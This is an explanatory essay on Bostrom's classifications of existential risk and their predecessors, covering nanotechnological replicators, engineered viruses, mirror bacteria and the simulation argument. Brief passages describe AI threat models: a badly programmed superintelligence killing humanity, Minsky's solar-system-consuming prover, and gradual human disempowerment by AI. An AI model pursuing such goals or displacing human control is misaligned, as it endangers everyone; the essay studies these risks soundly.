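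The line between bangs and crunches is also hard to draw. If a few thousand people survived a nuclear war and their descendants died out 10,000 years later, it would be unclear whether human life had "continued" long enough to make the outcome a crunch. No crunch lasts forever, since a society that never leaves the Earth must die out when the planet becomes uninhabitable.

Speed is also the only reason Bostrom classes the alien scenario as a whimper. In this scenario, an intergalactic civilization meets hostile aliens with better technology, or aliens whose physics experiments destabilize the vacuum of space. Destroying such a large civilization would take a relatively long time. If an accelerator on Earth destabilized the vacuum tomorrow, the result would be a bang. The alien scenario does not fit the definition of a whimper very well, because in a whimper a civilization itself evolves in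 a bad direction, whereas here outsiders destroy it.

More recent writers have taken slow disasters more seriously, mostly in connection with AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event causes extinction or irreversible decline, with "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes civilization to collapse permanently. If people survive, an accumulative collapse can be classed as one of Bostrom's crunches, which can develop at any speed. If it killed everyone over several generations, it would fall into the same gap as the loss of fertility.

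In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a process that needs no final shock. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, institutions depend less on people, who gradually lose influence over them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that both accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. On that assumption, the class again depends on whether very capable machines count as posthuman. The outcome is a shriek if they do, and a crunch if only people and their enhanced descendants can become posthuman.

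### The values inside the classes

Identifying a shriek requires deciding what is desirable. Bostrom accepts this but argues that some scenarios would be shrieks on most reasonable views. One is a world that reflects the preferences of a single selfish upload. In the worst case, such a world would be "worse than worthless".

Other cases depend much more on the choice of values. Bostrom notes that if "desirable" means desirable for the people alive now, current deaths, which he puts at 150,000 a day, are part of an ongoing and potentially existential disaster in the shriek class.

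Bangs also depend on the value judgment that existing is no worse than not existing. Bostrom mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope that people will choose to stop having children. If humanity did so in the mistaken belief that not existing was better, the result would be an existential disaster, though he considers this extremely improbable.

### The 2013 classes

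Bostrom changed the scheme in stages. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he discussed four families of scenarios: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. These were possible futures rather than kinds of disaster, and posthumanity could be a good one. In the abstract of a 2011 draft, *The concept of existential risk*, he announced "an improved classification scheme". The version published in 2013 again has four classes, but Bostrom defines them by technological maturity. By "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life.

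In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before it reaches maturity. How quickly this happens makes no difference.

In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Bostrom distinguishes three forms. In unrecovered collapse, civilization loses much of its present capability and never regains it. In plateauing, progress levels off far below maturity. In recurrent collapse, civilization falls and recovers in an endless cycle. Bostrom finds recurrent collapse hard to explain because its cause would have to be strong enough to destroy civilization but too weak to kill everyone, and would have to return each time people rebuilt, whatever they had learned from earlier collapses.

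In *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. The realisation is "unconsummated" if people never put their technology to good use, and "ephemeral" if they use it well at first but the arrangement was always bound to degenerate.

In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and something later destroys them. Bostrom includes this class for completeness. People today can affect what happens after maturity only by making sure humanity gets there in good condition. He also expects the risk to be low by then, because a mature civilization could spread across many planets, would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover and could use superintelligence to foresee threats.

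Applying both sets of definitions to the same cases shows what changed.

| Case | 2002 class | 2013 class |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden disaster kills everyone before maturity | Bang | Human extinction |
| Fertility slowly declines until nobody is left | None | Human extinction |
| Survivors of a nuclear war never rebuild | Crunch | Permanent stagnation: unrecovered collapse |
| A world government stops technology forever | Crunch | Permanent stagnation: plateauing |
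| Civilization collapses and recovers endlessly | Crunch, though not listed | Permanent stagnation: recurrent collapse |
| A selfish upload rules a mature civilization | Shriek | Flawed realisation: unconsummated |
| Competition that was inevitable from the start erodes what people value | Whimper | Flawed realisation: ephemeral |
| Aliens destroy a flourishing mature civilization | Whimper | Subsequent ruination |
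| A mature civilization with good prospects suddenly destroys itself | Bang | Subsequent ruination |
| A superintelligence kills everyone and continues to develop technology | Bang or shriek | Human extinction or flawed realisation |

Slow extinction now has a class, and the classification of the alien scenario no longer depends on how long the destruction takes. The old whimpers fall into two groups, depending on whether the decline was already inevitable when humanity reached maturity. This distinction matters in practice because people today might prevent an ephemeral realisation by establishing better arrangements in advance.

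Replacing posthumanity with maturity as the standard also reclassifies some cases that were clear before, because posthumanity concerns what people become and maturity concerns what they can do. An upload that took over the world and then prevented further progress would have caused a shriek under the 2002 scheme, but permanent stagnation under the 2013 one. A society that could enhance its members and permanently chose not to would be a crunch under the 2002 scheme. Under the 2013 scheme it could be mature, and it would be a failure only if it realized just a small part of the value available to it.

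A superintelligence that kills all humans is still hard to classify. If the machine counts as Earth-originating intelligent life, humanity in Bostrom's broad sense has not gone extinct, and the outcome resembles his example of a rich civilization of machines without consciousness, which is an unconsummated realisation. If the machine does not count, the outcome is human extinction. Either way, it is an existential catastrophe unless the machine's future is good.

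The 2002 names are still in use. The entry *Existential risk* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains the subject using bangs, crunches and shrieks, and gives "an unfriendly AI" as an example of a bang.

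## Earlier writing on human extinction

By 2002, other writers had already discussed most of the dangers that Bostrom sorted into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Judging by his references, he relied on one philosophical survey of extinction, Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996), and a good deal of futurist writing about nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and space. He did not cite Isaac Asimov, Jonathan Schell, Carl Sagan or Derek Parfit, although all four had written about the end of humanity in ways that resemble parts of his paper. He may still have read them or met their arguments second-hand.

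### How extinction became thinkable

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but in most of them somebody survives or the world begins again. Moynihan (2020) writes in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that the idea of humans disappearing for good while the universe continues without them arose in the last few centuries. Plato described cataclysms that wiped out earlier peoples, but he thought of them as part of an endless cycle. In the seventeenth century people began to accept that planets and suns could perish, but they generally assumed that the universe was full of inhabited worlds, so anything lost in one place would grow again in another.

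Fossils and telescopes undermined this confidence. By 1800 the French zoologist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species, and by about 1850 large telescopes had shown that space is mostly empty. People were also starting to calculate particular dangers and imagine them in detail. In 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande worked out how likely a comet was to hit the Earth. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills humanity and the rest of nature lives on. In 1844 the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky imagined people deliberately ending their own species after overpopulation and exhausted resources had ruined civilization.

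Moynihan credits two British scientists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, with the first coherent attempt to bring such ideas together, around 1930. They discussed humanity's long-term potential, the threats to it, space settlement and the biological enhancement of people. Haldane also observed that if civilization collapsed but people survived, an advanced civilization might never arise again. This is essentially what Bostrom called a "crunch" seventy years later, though he cites neither Haldane nor Bernal.

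Beard and Torres write in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024) that until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists agreed on only one process that could kill everyone, the running down of the universe in the remote future. Nuclear weapons became another candidate. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by filling the upper atmosphere with dust and blocking the sunlight. Their proposal made it easier to believe that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could do something similar.

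### Asimov's five classes

The biochemist and science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1979), in *A Choice of Catastrophes*, surveyed natural and man-made disasters and considered the most imminent ones, such as nuclear war and pollution, to be within human control. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, call his book the first full-length work of non-fiction to classify and explore the whole range of existential catastrophes. Kirkus Reviews' *A Choice of Catastrophes*, a notice from the year of publication, lists his five classes:

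1. The universe changes in a way that makes life impossible anywhere.
2. Something threatens the solar system.
3. Something threatens the Earth itself.
4. The human race dies out.
5. Civilization ends, and a few survivors lead short and miserable lives.

Asimov graded disasters by how much they would destroy. In Bostrom's scheme, disasters in Asimov's first four classes would be bangs if they killed everyone suddenly and soon, and those in the fifth would be crunches if the survivors never rebuilt. So Asimov had already included disasters with survivors in the same ranking as extinction. He had no class for a society that stays intact but stops developing, or for a technologically advanced future that turns out badly.

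### Nuclear war and the loss of future generations

In the early 1980s, several writers argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. The journalist Jonathan Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, asked readers to picture two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and may eventually repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance released into the environment sterilizes everybody but does no other harm, so the Earth gradually empties without anyone dying early. Schell called this loss of all future generations a "second death", separate from the deaths of the people now alive and in a sense even greater.

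Schell also argued that the risk of extinction differs in kind from every other risk because nobody would get another chance. Bostrom later made the same point about existential risks in general. But Schell also treated the stake as infinite. He reasoned that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity" and concluded that people must act as though a nuclear war would certainly end the species. But on this reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is as bad as an even chance, so people have no basis for deciding which danger to reduce first. Bostrom's framework allows such comparisons because it includes probability as one of the three dimensions of a risk.

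The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, preferred a finite number. He was writing about nuclear winter, the possibility that smoke from a nuclear war would darken and cool the Earth. In a companion study, Ehrlich and colleagues (1983), in *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*, concluded that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Some people had argued that a war killing everybody would be only about ten times worse than one killing several hundred million. Sagan replied that they had left out the people who would never be born. He assumed that the population stayed constant, that an average life lasted about 100 years, and that humanity survived for ten million years, a typical period for a successful species. His total implies a population of about 5 billion:

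10,000,000 years / 100 years per lifetime = 100,000 successive lifetimes

100,000 × 5 billion people = 500 trillion people

That is about a million times the number of deaths in the smaller war. Sagan called extinction "the undoing of the human enterprise" and also mentioned other measures of the loss, including culture, science and the significance of the lives of everyone's ancestors.

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for perhaps another billion years. He expected most people to think the opposite. Moynihan includes the book in his timeline because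 it showed why total extinction would be uniquely bad.

All three comparisons depend on what the survivors do. If the remaining 1% never rebuilt, Parfit's first war would also destroy most of humanity's future, and the gap between the two wars would be much smaller. Bostrom's definition covers this case because it refers to lost potential as well as extinction. Bostrom gave no estimate in 2002 of how many people might live in the future, although Sagan had published one in 1983.

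### Leslie's list of hazards

Bostrom owed more to Leslie than to any other earlier writer. Leslie's *The End of the World* does much more than list dangers. It has two chapters on the dangers, one on judging the risks, one called "Why Prolong Human History?" and two on the doomsday argument, a controversial attempt to infer humanity's prospects from a person's place in the order of births. Its publisher advertised it as "the first comprehensive survey", which overlooks Asimov. Bostrom calls the book "excellent" and refers readers to its first two chapters for more detail on several bangs. He also uses it for figures on plutonium, past mass extinctions and the ethics of extinction.

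The engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced Leslie's list of hazards in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review in Times Higher Education. The list has seven well-known risks, seven natural disasters and nine man-made ones, followed by a group that Leslie called "risks from philosophy". Nearly all of Bostrom's bangs have a counterpart on it.

| Bostrom's entry | Closest entry in Leslie |
|---|---|
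| Bang: misuse of nanotechnology, deliberate or accidental | Disaster from nanotechnology |
| Bang: nuclear holocaust | Nuclear war |
| Bang: shutdown of a simulation | None |
| Bang: badly programmed superintelligence | Disasters connected with computers |
| Bang: genetically engineered biological agent | Biological warfare; disaster from genetic engineering |
| Bang: physics disasters | A new big bang in the laboratory; an all-destroying phase transition |
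| Bang: naturally occurring disease | Disease |
| Bang: asteroid or comet impact | Hits by asteroids and comets |
| Bang: runaway global warming | Greenhouse effect |
| Crunch: resource depletion or ecological destruction | Poisoning by pollution, in part |
| Crunch: static society, "dysgenic" pressures, technological arrest | None |
| Shriek: flawed superintelligence | Disasters connected with computers, in part |
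| Shriek: take-over by an upload, totalitarian regime | None |
| Whimper: erosion of values by evolution | None |
| Whimper: killed by an extraterrestrial civilization | Annihilation by extraterrestrials |

Leslie even listed a catch-all, "something-we-know-not-what", once among the natural disasters and once among the man-made ones. The resemblance does not extend to Bostrom's other three classes. Leslie was writing about extinction, so he had little reason to list societies that stagnate or posthuman worlds that go wrong.

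Bostrom also left some of Leslie's risks out of his bangs, namely supernovae, volcanic eruptions, pollution, chemical warfare and the breakdown of a complex system. He treated damage to the ozone layer, one of Leslie's well-known risks, as endurable.

Leslie's risks from philosophy included religious beliefs, Schopenhauer's pessimism and negative utilitarianism, a theory that gives priority to reducing suffering and might therefore favour ending all life. Beard and Torres argue that Bostrom also lost this attention to ideology and concentrated almost entirely on technology. That is only partly true, since ideology drives the repressive world governments among his crunches and shrieks. But he has no separate category for dangerous ideas, and says much less about who would want to destroy the world than about how they could do it.

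Leslie was inclined to put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at up to 70%. Bracewell complained that Leslie had discussed risk assessment at length and then simply reported an inclination, when standard actuarial methods could have combined the separate risks. But those methods would need a probability for each danger, and for dangers such as nanotechnology there were no past cases from which to calculate one.

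### The futurists and Bill Joy

Bostrom relied mainly on futurists for hazards that did not yet exist. He took the self-replicating machines in both nanotechnology bangs from Drexler's books. He used the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecasts of growing computing power, from *Mind Children* and *Robot*, in discussing the simulation that shuts down and the badly programmed superintelligence. For the superintelligence, he also cited a 1993 essay on the "coming technological singularity" by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, and a 2001 work on giving machines friendly goals by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

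Hanson wrote or co-wrote eight of the references, more than anyone except Bostrom. His article on what would happen if uploads came before artificial intelligence is a source for the shriek in which one upload takes over. Bostrom used Hanson's paper on a race to colonize space for the evolutionary whimper. Hanson's paper on why no alien civilizations are visible supports the indirect way of estimating the total risk.

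Moynihan records that in 2000 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the whole solar system into computing equipment and exterminate humanity by accident. Bostrom's example of a badly programmed superintelligence is almost the same, but his references don't include Minsky's suggestion, and he refers readers only to Yudkowsky for further analysis.

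Bill Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Bostrom mentions it in a note to the list of bangs, rather than as a source for any one entry, and says that the controversy over it had drawn attention to some of these issues. The same note includes the *Discover* magazine article "20 Ways the World Could End". Bostrom shared many of Joy's concerns, but he doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a commercially valuable technology. He recommended influencing the order in which technologies arrive.

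Bostrom's choice of sources affects how much attention the paper gives each risk. He puts nanotechnology first and returns to it throughout his policy section, while Leslie treats it as one entry among many. Many of Bostrom's futurist sources were working papers or web pages by people who knew one another, and their forecasts had received much less outside criticism than, for example, estimates of asteroid impacts.

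### What was new in 2002

Moynihan dates the term "existential risk" to Bostrom's paper. Asimov and Haldane had already included disasters that leave survivors, and Bostrom cites Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) as an example of a society that stops progress. His contribution was to define the category by the permanent loss of potential, which grouped extinction, comfortable stagnation and a badly flawed posthuman future together.

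The four classes were new as a set, and the shrieks and the evolutionary whimper have the least precedent in earlier surveys of extinction. Bostrom defines the classes by outcome, but within them he mostly lists causes, much as his predecessors had. Beard and Torres call this earlier method the "etiological approach", in which researchers identify a cause, such as an asteroid or a virus, trace the steps from there to catastrophe and look for a way to interrupt them.

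Bostrom also offered a common policy analysis. Parts of it were familiar, since Schell had stressed that there would be no second chance, and in 1948 Albert Einstein had called for a supranational organization with sole control of nuclear weapons. Bostrom argued that a whole group of dangers shared these features and others, such as the neglect of future generations' interests and the difficulty of estimating the probabilities. An asteroid and an engineered virus need different defences, but in both cases every country benefits from prevention and has an incentive to leave the cost to others. Identifying such shared problems may be the most useful thing about having a single category. Bostrom's complaint that there was little systematic work also applies to the category as a whole, since he acknowledged a "vast literature" on preventing nuclear war and said he had nothing to add to it.

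Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field from the 2002 paper. They describe a first wave of research founded on transhumanism and total utilitarianism, and argue that its dependence on values few people share limited its subject matter and its appeal. The paper's transhumanism is plain from its use of posthumanity as a yardstick, but the evidence for its total utilitarianism is weaker. For that, Beard and Torres rely partly on Bostrom's calculations of the enormous number of future lives, which he published in 2003. In 2002 he left open what makes a future desirable.

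Beard and Bronson instead place the "true foundation" of the study of existential risk with scientists and philosophers who worked during and shortly after the Second World War. Some had helped build the atomic bomb, and in 1945 they founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn the public about it. In 1955 Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others declared that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. SJ Beard co-wrote both histories, which are compatible if one dates an academic field and the other dates the first organized effort to understand and prevent human extinction. Bostrom cites neither the *Bulletin* nor the 1955 declaration.

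## Self-replicating weapons: nanotechnology and engineered viruses

The first "bang" on Bostrom's list is the deliberate release of "replicators", bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves. They might cause human extinction by eating the biosphere, poisoning it, burning it or blocking out the sunlight.

His reasoning has four steps:

1. The replicators feed on common matter, so an attacker needs only a few to begin with.
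2. A destructive replicator seems much easier to build than a defence against it. The defence would be an "active shield", Drexler's name for a worldwide immune system made of nanomachines.
3. The weapon will therefore probably arrive before the shield. In between comes a period of vulnerability, when the world has to keep the technology away from anyone who would use it to destroy.
4. That will be hard, because production requires no rare isotopes and no large factories that inspectors could find.

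Most of the argument depends on the second step, for which Bostrom offers no calculation. If the shield came first, there would be no period of vulnerability. Bill Joy had also objected in his *Wired* article that the shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. Bostrom takes the period of vulnerability seriously enough to argue, later in the paper, for force as a last resort against a state that refuses to regulate the technology.

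### A doubling example

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, put numbers on the scenario. "Ecophagy" is his word for the eating of the biosphere. He estimated that the simplest replicator able to live on natural matter would weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. All the carbon in living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of such machines. Starting from a single replicator, and ignoring every obstacle:

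number of doublings = log₂(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 109

109 × 100 seconds = 10,900 seconds, or about 3 hours

| Doublings | Time | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 kg |
| 80 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2,000 tonnes |
| 100 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 2 billion tonnes |
| 109 | 3 hours 2 minutes | 1.1 trillion tonnes |

More than halfway through, the whole population would still weigh about as much as a bag of sugar or two. Freitas's figure is closer to two hours, because in his formula each finished part of a half-built machine starts work immediately. The copying time is a guess about a machine that nobody has designed. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives a more cautious estimate of 1,000 seconds for a replicator of a billion atoms. At that speed, the process would take a little over a day.

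### What would slow replicators down

Freitas's main purpose was to find the obstacles, one of which is distance. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single place would need about a month to reach the whole Earth, though an attacker could shorten this by releasing them in many places. The supply of chemical elements is another obstacle. Existing nanomachine designs need much more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower, which would turn the three hours in the example above into about five days. Very slow replicators would also have to consume the biosphere faster than it regrows, and Freitas estimated that it could replace between 0.4% and 10% of its mass each year.

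The most restrictive limit is waste heat. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as machinery releases energy, and the Earth can lose that energy only by radiating it into space. Freitas considered the final doubling, when the replicators consume the remaining half of the biosphere:

shortest time for the last doubling = energy released / (heat the Earth radiates at a given temperature − sunlight it absorbs)

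He assumed that building each kilogram of replicators would release 100 million joules. The replicators would need about 20 months to finish without warming the planet by more than about 4 °C, roughly the point at which he thought climatologists would notice at once. Working faster would make the planet hotter. At an average temperature of 100 °C, the last doubling would take roughly two weeks, and above that temperature the water in the replicators' food would boil.

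Freitas concluded that all the scenarios he examined would allow early detection. The 20-month estimate depends heavily on the energy figure. Drexler had calculated that the theoretical minimum might be a thousand times lower, which would reduce 20 months to about 14 hours, although Freitas knew of no design that could come close to it. The heat limit also matters less if the replicators do not eat the biosphere. In one scenario, solar-powered replicators multiply in the air until they block out the sun. They could do this in two days, with about three and a half hours between the first measurable dimming and complete darkness. He thought sensitive dust monitors could give an earlier warning.

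Detection is useful only if someone can respond. Freitas's response is a fleet of defensive nanorobots, built and positioned in advance, so he assumes that the active shield already exists. His analysis is good evidence that a world with a shield could survive, but during Bostrom's period of vulnerability people might observe the planet warming for 20 months and be unable to stop it.

Freitas gives reasons to doubt that attack is easier than defence. Disabling a complicated machine usually takes fewer resources than building one, and attackers have to hide while they multiply. But he concedes that once the replicators stop multiplying and start destroying, the defenders' only fully effective advantage is what they prepared beforehand. He recommends an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate by themselves, infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface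 by satellite, and a long-term research programme on defences.

### Arms races between states

Bostrom expects states with nanotechnology to threaten one another even if a shield could stop a terrorist. He relies on Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which applies two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if each side gains a significant advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis is unstable if each side gains one by moving first.

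Gubrud argues that nuclear weapons eventually produced a stalemate, because neither superpower could expect to win a war and extra warheads changed little. If both sides instead had factories that copied themselves, doubling in number every 15 minutes, a country that started an hour late would be four doublings behind and face 16 times as many weapons. Gubrud thinks even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful first strike. Neither side could safely wait, and the build-up would slow only as they began to run out of matter and energy, perhaps within hours.

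The crisis instability comes from how close the two forces would be. In the oceans and in space, huge numbers of small weapons from both sides would share the same territory. As their numbers grew, opposing weapons would be closer together and could destroy each other faster. An attacker who struck everywhere at once could do great damage before the other side's warning signals arrived. Missile submarines made the Cold War safer because they were hard to find, but swarms of tiny sensors would make them impossible to hide.

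Gubrud's own discussion gives some reasons for doubt. He considered it unrealistic to expect rivals to be exactly matched, and he thought nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined. He also thought a freely replicating "genocide germ", the weapon at the top of Bostrom's list, would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against and would be useless against an enemy whose war machine ran without people. If he was right, the deliberate release of replicators is mainly a danger from people who do not care whether they survive. The danger from states would be a very fast and destructive war, which requires self-copying factories but no replicators loose in the wild.

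### Why accidents rank lower

"Gray goo", the accidental escape of replicators, is only sixth among the bangs. Engineers have many ways to prevent it. They could avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working. They could also seal the machines behind a wall. According to the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a one-centimetre wall would be to a micron-sized device what a wall kilometres thick is to a person. Freitas agreed that replicators able to eat the biosphere were very unlikely to arise by accident, since even building them on purpose would take long, focused effort.

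Bostrom adds that people may not use the safe designs. Nuclear engineers could have built only reactors, which cannot destroy the planet, but governments wanted bombs and then kept them on hair-trigger alert. A military nanotechnology programme might accept similar risks. A state might make its weapons slightly unsafe on purpose, because a threat that could get out of control is more frightening.

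### Molecular manufacturing since 2002

Drexler, who introduced the idea of gray goo in 1986, later argued that nobody needed to build self-replicating machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarized a paper in which he and Chris Phoenix concluded that non-replicating manufacturing systems would be simpler and more efficient. He complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered public debate and drawn attention away from more serious issues, including strategic competition.

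This considerably weakens the case for worrying about accidental gray goo, since a company with a better way to make things has no reason to build a replicator that can survive in the wild. It weakens the case for worrying about deliberate misuse less, because an attacker would want the replicator itself. It hardly affects Gubrud's argument about an arms race, because "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", by Drexler and Phoenix, still involves exponential growth in production, and that growth makes the arms race unstable.

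A more basic doubt is whether the technology is possible. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the atoms they handled and too sticky to let go of them. The physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society were also critical. Drexler told Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organization, that the critics had misunderstood him and that building "atom by atom" was an inaccurate popular description of his proposal. According to its notes of the conversation (Open Philanthropy, 2015), he had used the phrase "universal assembler" in a heading but did not mean that assemblers could be universal in the strongest sense.

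Nobody has yet built the kind of assembler Bostrom described, let alone a replicator that can feed itself outdoors. His ranking therefore looks worse as a guide to near-term danger than it did in 2002. Nobody has shown that the hazard is impossible, but the technology behind it has hardly advanced towards it, while biologists have made rapid progress with replicators that already exist.

### Engineered viruses and the mousepox experiment

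Bostrom lists a genetically engineered "doomsday virus" fifth. It resembles the nanotechnology case in most respects: a virus copies itself using matter from its hosts, a small laboratory can produce one, and vaccines may come too late. But a virus can multiply only inside its hosts, so it could not consume the biosphere. To cause extinction, it would have to reach even isolated groups and kill people with unusual resistance.

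Bostrom's main evidence is an experiment in which Australian researchers accidentally created a deadlier strain of mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people. They had modified the virus to make mice infertile, hoping to control mouse plagues, but the new strain killed every unprotected mouse. Bostrom reports that it also killed half of the vaccinated mice, while *Dual-use decision making* reports that it killed all of them, as well as 60% of mice with genetic resistance. The worry was that a similar change might make smallpox deadlier or help it to overcome its vaccine.

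The researchers published their results in 2001. Bostrom found this the most worrying part because he could not see how to contain dangerous findings in a field that publishes openly. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes the Australian government's argument for publication, which was that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing what it could do. Publication warns careful scientists but also informs malicious ones, and its net effect depends on how many there are of each and what they already know.

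In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. In 2004 the US National Research Council introduced the term "dual use dilemma" for beneficial research that others could misuse. Yet according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, the subject received little attention until a dispute over experiments that made a bird flu virus spread more easily. They add that the debate had largely moved from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse, to biosafety, which concerns accidents. Bostrom had thought accidents were the smaller concern in nanotechnology because engineers could design safe machines from the start. That reasoning may apply less to biology, where researchers often work with organisms that evolved to spread.

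### Mirror bacteria

The closest biological counterpart to Bostrom's replicator is a mirror bacterium, which he did not mention. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite set. In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists, warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that one might escape much of the immune protection of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it either.

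Such an organism would share the main features of Bostrom's first hazard. It could multiply in the open environment, and a defence would have to protect whole ecosystems as well as people. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria and mirror molecules, but the science is much firmer than that behind a diamond robot. Adamala and colleagues thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to make one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, while research on mirror molecules for uses such as medicines could continue. Bostrom doubted anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential. Mirror bacteria may be easier to give up, because most of the expected benefits come from the molecules rather than the living organism.

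### How much skill an attacker needs

Biological weapons require no rare ingredient, but for now they are not within everyone's reach because laboratory work takes skill. AI systems could reduce the skill needed. Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence than a written quiz because people can know what to do and still fail at the bench, but its results apply only to novices and to models that are now well out of date.

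In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the AI company Anthropic treated the model as having reached its risk threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. This was a judgment about when to apply safeguards and did not demonstrate that novices could succeed. In November, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons, which would include a doomsday virus. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

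## Shutdown of a simulated world

The third bang on Bostrom's list is the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people are living. Bostrom ranked it below misused nanotechnology and nuclear war but above badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses, and gave it only two paragraphs. Future people with enormous computers might run many detailed simulations of past civilizations. Most human minds could then be simulated, and the simulators could stop the program at any time, because of something people in the simulation did or for reasons of their own.

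Bostrom expected some readers to find it frivolous to list shutdown alongside nuclear war. He answered that leaving it out would be "intellectually dishonest" unless someone refuted the argument behind it. This justifies including shutdown but not ranking it third, which would require some idea of how likely simulators are to stop a simulation. Bostrom gives no estimate of that likelihood.

Bostrom set out the simulation argument in a separate manuscript. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he recalls spending a couple of years trying a rough version on colleagues during conference coffee breaks. He worked out the final form one evening at Yale, on the way to the gym and during his workout.

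### Three alternatives and a formula

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilization at humanity's present level survives to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilization runs a significant number of "ancestor-simulations", which are simulations of the people it descended from.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

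He starts with computing power. By one estimate he cites, a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. The cost of simulating every human brain in history would be roughly:

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds a year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second

Bostrom gives the product as 10³³ to 10³⁶. The correct figures are about fifteen times larger, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion. Even at the high end of the corrected range, the planet-sized computer could simulate the whole of human mental history more than 60,000 times a second. Simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because only what somebody was looking at would have to be filled in. If a person noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory or rerun the last few seconds.

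The formula needs three numbers: the fraction of civilizations that become posthuman (f_P), the fraction of those that are interested in ancestor-simulations (f_I), and the average number of simulations that each interested civilization runs (N). For every real history there are f_P × f_I × N simulated ones, so the simulated share of all people is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Suppose 10% of civilizations become posthuman, 1% of those are interested in simulating histories like ours, and each of these runs a million simulations. There are then 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, and 99.9% of people are simulated. Lowering any one of the three numbers far enough would avoid this result.

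| Become posthuman | Interested | Simulations each | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 1% |

The second row illustrates the first alternative, and the third row illustrates the second. Bostrom's estimate of computing power is meant to rule out the last row, where simulations are scarce even among interested civilizations. The formula also assumes that simulated histories contain as many people, on average, as real ones. In 2011 Bostrom and Kulczycki reported a bug in the original argument and proposed two repairs. Both preserve the conclusion, according to *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's annotated guide to the debate.

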